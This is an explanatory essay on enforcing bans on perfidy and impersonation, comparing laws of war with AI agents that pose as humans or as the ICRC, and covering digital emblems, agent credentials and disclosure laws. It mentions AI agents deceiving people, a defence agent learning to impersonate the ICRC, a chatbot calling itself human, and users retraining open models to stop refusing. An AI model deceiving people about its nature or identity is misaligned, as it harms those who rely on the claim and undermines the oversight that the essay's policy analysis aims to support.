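No international police force enforces the ban on perfidy. Armies that have kept the rule have mostly done so for their own reasons, which many people who run AI systems don't share.

### Why armies keep the rule

An army that fakes surrenders makes it harder for its own soldiers to surrender. Both sides need the white flag to work and may need it again soon, and each can usually tell which side abused it. In the Gulf War, this shared interest survived several false surrenders. One war is weak evidence, and a reliable rate of compliance would be hard to calculate for any war, because investigators write reports about ambushes, while ordinary surrenders are recorded only in the number of prisoners.

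The law also gives soldiers a personal reason to be recognisable, which Corn describes as a trade. A lawful combatant has "combatant immunity", which means that an enemy who captures him may hold him until the war ends but may not prosecute him for killing and destruction that the laws of war allow. In return, he wears a sign that people can recognise from a distance and carries his weapons openly, which makes him easier to shoot. President George W. Bush refused Taliban fighters prisoner-of-war status because their forces had not met such conditions. A US court rejected John Walker Lindh's claim to immunity on similar grounds, as he had fought with the Taliban.

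Corn thinks this trade is not enough. Members of rebel groups in civil wars cannot earn immunity no matter how openly they fight, and some experts believe that a state's soldiers keep theirs even when they fight in disguise. That leaves the threat of punishment for perfidy, which Corn also considers too weak.

Armies can also discipline their own members. A commander who wants the enemy to honor his side's white flags can forbid his troops to misuse them and punish those who do.

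A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice has no commander, and he loses almost nothing when parents stop trusting such calls, because thousands of other people share the damage. Banks, telephone companies and large AI firms are more like armies, because they expect to stay in business and would lose customers if nobody trusted a call or a chat. Legislators could offer them something like combatant immunity, such as lower penalties for an agent's unforeseen acts if the operator had registered its agents, kept full records and made the agents admit to being AI.

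### Twenty-six years to a jury

Criminal trials have done little to enforce the rule against perfidy. Jackson found few international prosecutions, and the American cases against Skorzeny, Jawad and al-Nashiri all involved captured enemies. Courts have much less opportunity to judge perfidy when the suspect is held by the state he fought for.

The USS Cole case shows how slow a prosecution can be even with the accused in custody. The bombing was in October 2000, and al-Nashiri has been in American custody since 2002. A Pentagon news story, *Nashiri Reserves Plea in USS Cole Bombing Case* (2011), lists perfidy first among the nine charges against him. The court then spent years on pretrial disputes over secret evidence, much of it about his torture in CIA prisons, according to a news report reposted in Hands Off Cain's *Pentagon Official Rejects Plea Deal in U.S.S. Cole Bombing Case*. Parents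 of sailors killed in the bombing have died waiting for the case to end. Some survivors and relatives supported a plea deal that would have spared them years of appeals, but Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, rejected it.

Jury selection in the USS Cole trial began on 2 November 2026 (Al-Monitor, *Trial of accused USS Cole attack mastermind opens at Guantanamo*, 2026). By 19 November the court had chosen eight jurors and gone into recess (Rosenberg, *Guantanamo Dispatches*, 2026). The US military could go on holding the accused indefinitely even if he is acquitted (Rosenberg, *Guantanamo Dispatch*, 2026).

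Much of the delay came from how the United States treated al-Nashiri, not from any difficulty in the law of perfidy. A verdict on that charge would still be valuable, because very few decisions address whether civilian clothes and a friendly wave amount to perfidy. But the jury could acquit him of perfidy and convict him of terrorism. A trial that took a quarter of a century to start is also unlikely to deter a commander planning a disguised attack.

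### Finding the operator

In the Cole case, prosecutors could start with the two men in the boat. After a deception by an AI agent, investigators may have only accounts, messages and internet addresses. They have to trace the account to the computer the agent ran on, then to whoever paid for it, and finally to whoever wrote the instructions. An operator can rent accounts and computers under a false name or hijack them from an innocent owner. AISI itself alerted GitHub to the fake accounts of July 2026, which a hostile operator would not have done.

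The company that runs the model can sometimes shorten the search. Anthropic could describe the Russian-linked spying group in detail because the group used Anthropic's own service. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an openly downloadable model privately, so its developer has no record of the conversations, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Dennett's proposal to hold AI companies liable for misuse would therefore work best for hosted services. Liability could deter a company from releasing its next model openly, but people would still have the copies they already downloaded.

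The remaining option is to trace impersonators through the services they use. A scam call with a cloned voice travels over a telephone network, and the money usually goes through an account. The account may be easier to trace than the voice, though the scammer can move the money on within minutes. Tracing payments doesn't help when someone uses an AI persona to get a soldier's coordinates, because that requires no payment.

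### Proving what the operator knew

Under the military draft, an operator breaks the rule if he learns that a system is betraying protected trust and lets it continue. This gives operators a reason not to read their logs. A workable version would require them to keep and review logs. It would also treat a warning as knowledge, so that an operator who had received a complaint from the ICRC could no longer claim ignorance that his network was posing as the ICRC's.

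Civil law can avoid the problem by making a business answer for what its system says, whatever anyone intended. Perkins Coie's *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting* (2024) describes how Air Canada's customer service bot wrongly told a customer that he qualified for a discount. A tribunal in British Columbia made the airline honour it, although the airline's published policy contradicted the bot. Perkins Coie also describes Utah's 2024 AI law, under which a company could not defend itself against a consumer claim by saying that a bot had made the statement.

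That approach is fair when the penalty is a refund or a fine. It would be unfair to imprison an officer for a tactic that a machine invented without his knowledge, so in war the approach could apply only to the responsibility of the state.

### When the state is the operator

States write the exemptions to such rules and control much of the evidence of violations. The EU's disclosure duty does not cover military systems or AI that the law authorises for fighting crime. An army accused of using an AI agent posing as a human medic to ambush a checkpoint could classify the system's records, much as the United States kept evidence about al-Nashiri's treatment secret.

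An adversary might capture the system and run it again to see whom it impersonates. But the captor would have reasons to tamper with the result, so the test would persuade outsiders only if a neutral body had supervised it. Courts and legislators in a democracy can do more at home, where they could require police to obtain a warrant before using an AI persona and to give the records to a judge afterwards. Intelligence services that operate abroad rarely face such checks from the people they deceive.

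### A red cross that is hard to forge

Some false claims would be easier to expose if the real signal were hard to copy. Anyone can put a red cross on a website, so since 2020 the ICRC has been developing an emblem that computers can check. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organization chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations with states and experts.

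ADEM uses digital signatures. The signer keeps one number secret, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone who has the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out how this works for a hospital:

1. The hospital writes a statement that IHL protects certain internet addresses, adds the dates between which the statement is valid, and signs it. This signed statement is the emblem.
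2. An authority, such as a government or a non-governmental organisation, signs an endorsement. It confirms that the public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems, and it can limit them to particular addresses.
3. The hospital and the authority record their main keys in public logs, so that neither can later deny having used them.
4. A military operator who is considering an attack collects the emblem and the endorsement, checks the signatures and dates, and looks for an authority he trusts.

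Attackers are therefore the people who most need to check the emblem. They will not check it if doing so warns the target, just as a pilot would not look for a red cross on a roof if looking set off an alarm. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, say that an attacker must be able to check the emblem without the hospital noticing. They also want no central body to issue emblems or approve their use, because no such body does this for painted emblems.

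A valid emblem proves that a particular organisation claimed protection for an address and shows who vouched for it, but it does not prove that the claim is true. A government at war could endorse a server that runs both a hospital's records and an artillery network. The specification forbids this, but nobody can tell from a signature what else a server does. If investigators later found the artillery software, the signature would help them because the false claim would be signed with the government's key, whereas a painted cross does not show who painted it. The government could still say that someone had stolen its key.

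Trust between enemies is harder to arrange. Linker's specification gives no firm rule about whose keys to accept, and suggests that military units could accept those of their own state or its allies. But the hospitals an army is most likely to attack are on the other side, and the obvious authority to vouch for them would be the enemy's government. Those hospitals would need an endorsement from a neutral organisation that both armies trust.

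A missing emblem is very weak evidence that a hospital is unprotected. IHL protects hospitals with or without an emblem, and the head of a Geneva foundation that works on cyber threats told Swissinfo (*The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*) that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt the digital version. If attackers treated every unmarked server as a legitimate target, the poorest hospitals would be most at risk.

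### Testing and standards

Kwik and Wiese mention in their Lieber Institute article that NATO's cyber defence centre, CCDCOE, included ADEM in an exercise. Linker's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) dates the first test with NATO to 2025. Neither reports results. Such an exercise could show whether operators can find and check the emblem while they work, but not whether a real enemy would respect it, because the attackers are colleagues. Linker, the lead designer, says the project's success depends on whether attackers are willing to take the signal into account.

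Laurent Gisel of the ICRC is optimistic. He told Swissinfo that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire, but the opposite happened.

The emblem is still years from use. The ICRC presented the prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026 and expects testing to take several more years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on digital emblems. Under its charter, in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group must finish a list of requirements, then an architecture, and then a protocol. In July 2026 it had adopted only a draft of the requirements, and ADEM was one of several related proposals, according to the IETF's list of documents. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is working on standards in parallel.

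States would then have to write the emblem into IHL. According to Swissinfo, they could amend the technical annex to AP I, which already specifies the flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Gisel says writing the emblem into the law would allow the existing rules on emblems, including states' duty to suppress abuse, to apply fully to the digital version. It would also settle part of the dispute about whether electronic data can count as a protected sign.

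Kwik and Wiese describe a scenario in which a defence agent learns to pose as the ICRC. They think such an agent is extremely unlikely to fake a certificate, so it probably could not use the digital emblem as a disguise. It could still put up a website with an ordinary red cross, which might fool attackers who did not check for a signature.

### Credentials for AI agents

The same method could identify AI agents in civilian life. A registrar would check who an operator is, then sign a credential that links the operator's name to a public key. When the agent contacted a bank, the bank would send it a random number, the agent would sign the number with its private key, and the bank would check the signature. A thief who recorded the exchange could not reuse the signature, because the next number would be different. Stanford HAI's proposed token, which an AI would produce on request, is a version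 of this. The method would also support the European Commission's view that agents should disclose whom they act for, because the recipient could check the disclosure.

A valid credential shows that the agent holds a key registered to a particular operator. Checking it would expose a caller that falsely claims to be an assistant working for somebody's daughter. It would not show whether the agent is telling the truth about anything else, or whether the operator is a shell company.

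A missing credential does not show that a caller is human. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 calls, 700 from people and 300 from AI agents, and 250 of the agents present credentials. Of the 750 callers without credentials, 50 are AI agents. Staff who assumed that such a caller was human would be right 14 times in 15, but the 50 agents would probably include nearly every fraudster.

One answer is to ask people to prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* proposes a digital credential that lets someone show a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. A missing credential would then be a reason for suspicion, but people who could not get one would be locked out, and a real person could lend or sell theirs to an AI agent. Asking for proof works better in closed groups than on the open telephone network. A bank can require customers to log in before it discusses their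 accounts. A family can agree on an emergency password, which costs nothing and works even against a perfect clone of a relative's voice, as long as nobody tells the caller the password.

### Taking companies to court

Disclosure rules are easiest to enforce against companies, because the evidence is in their own records. For example, a court can make a firm that sells human coaching produce payroll records that show whether it has any coaches.

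Customers of Noom, a weight-loss app, tried to enforce a rule of this kind in 2022. They alleged that the company had promised them plans from human coaches but that the coaches were bots. Perkins Coie reports that they relied partly on California's bot law and that the parties reached a settlement valued at $56 million. The customers had also accused Noom of misleading them in other ways, so the sum does not show what the bot claim was worth. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Noom had broken the bot law or whether customers could sue under it at all.

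The bot law does not expressly give them that right. Perkins Coie says that the state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. That figure is not in Section 17941, but it matches the civil penalty in California's unfair competition law. The firm also says that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, may treat some undisclosed bots as a deceptive practice. The firm sees more risk for companies whose customers pay for contact with people, as on a dating app. This is close to the civilian draft's test of whether someone is likely to rely on the other party being human.

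| Law | Applies from | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| California bot law | July 2019 | Attorney general; no express right for customers |
| SB 243, companion chatbots | January 2026 | People injured by a violation |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Market surveillance authorities; anyone may complain to them |
| AB 1609, customer service | January 2027 | Public prosecutors only |

The newer laws have had little time to build an enforcement record, since AB 1609 is not yet in force and the European duty has applied for only four months. Who enforces each law will probably matter as much as its wording. If 20,000 people could each show that an undisclosed companion chatbot had injured them, SB 243 would entitle them to at least $20 million in total, which would give their lawyers good reason to bring the case. Under AB 1609, a misled customer can only complain and hope that a busy prosecutor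 takes up the case.

The June version of AB 1609, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, excused a business that could not comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control. A company whose chatbot had learned to call itself human might try that defence. The defence should fail, because the company chose the chatbot, could test it and could switch it off.
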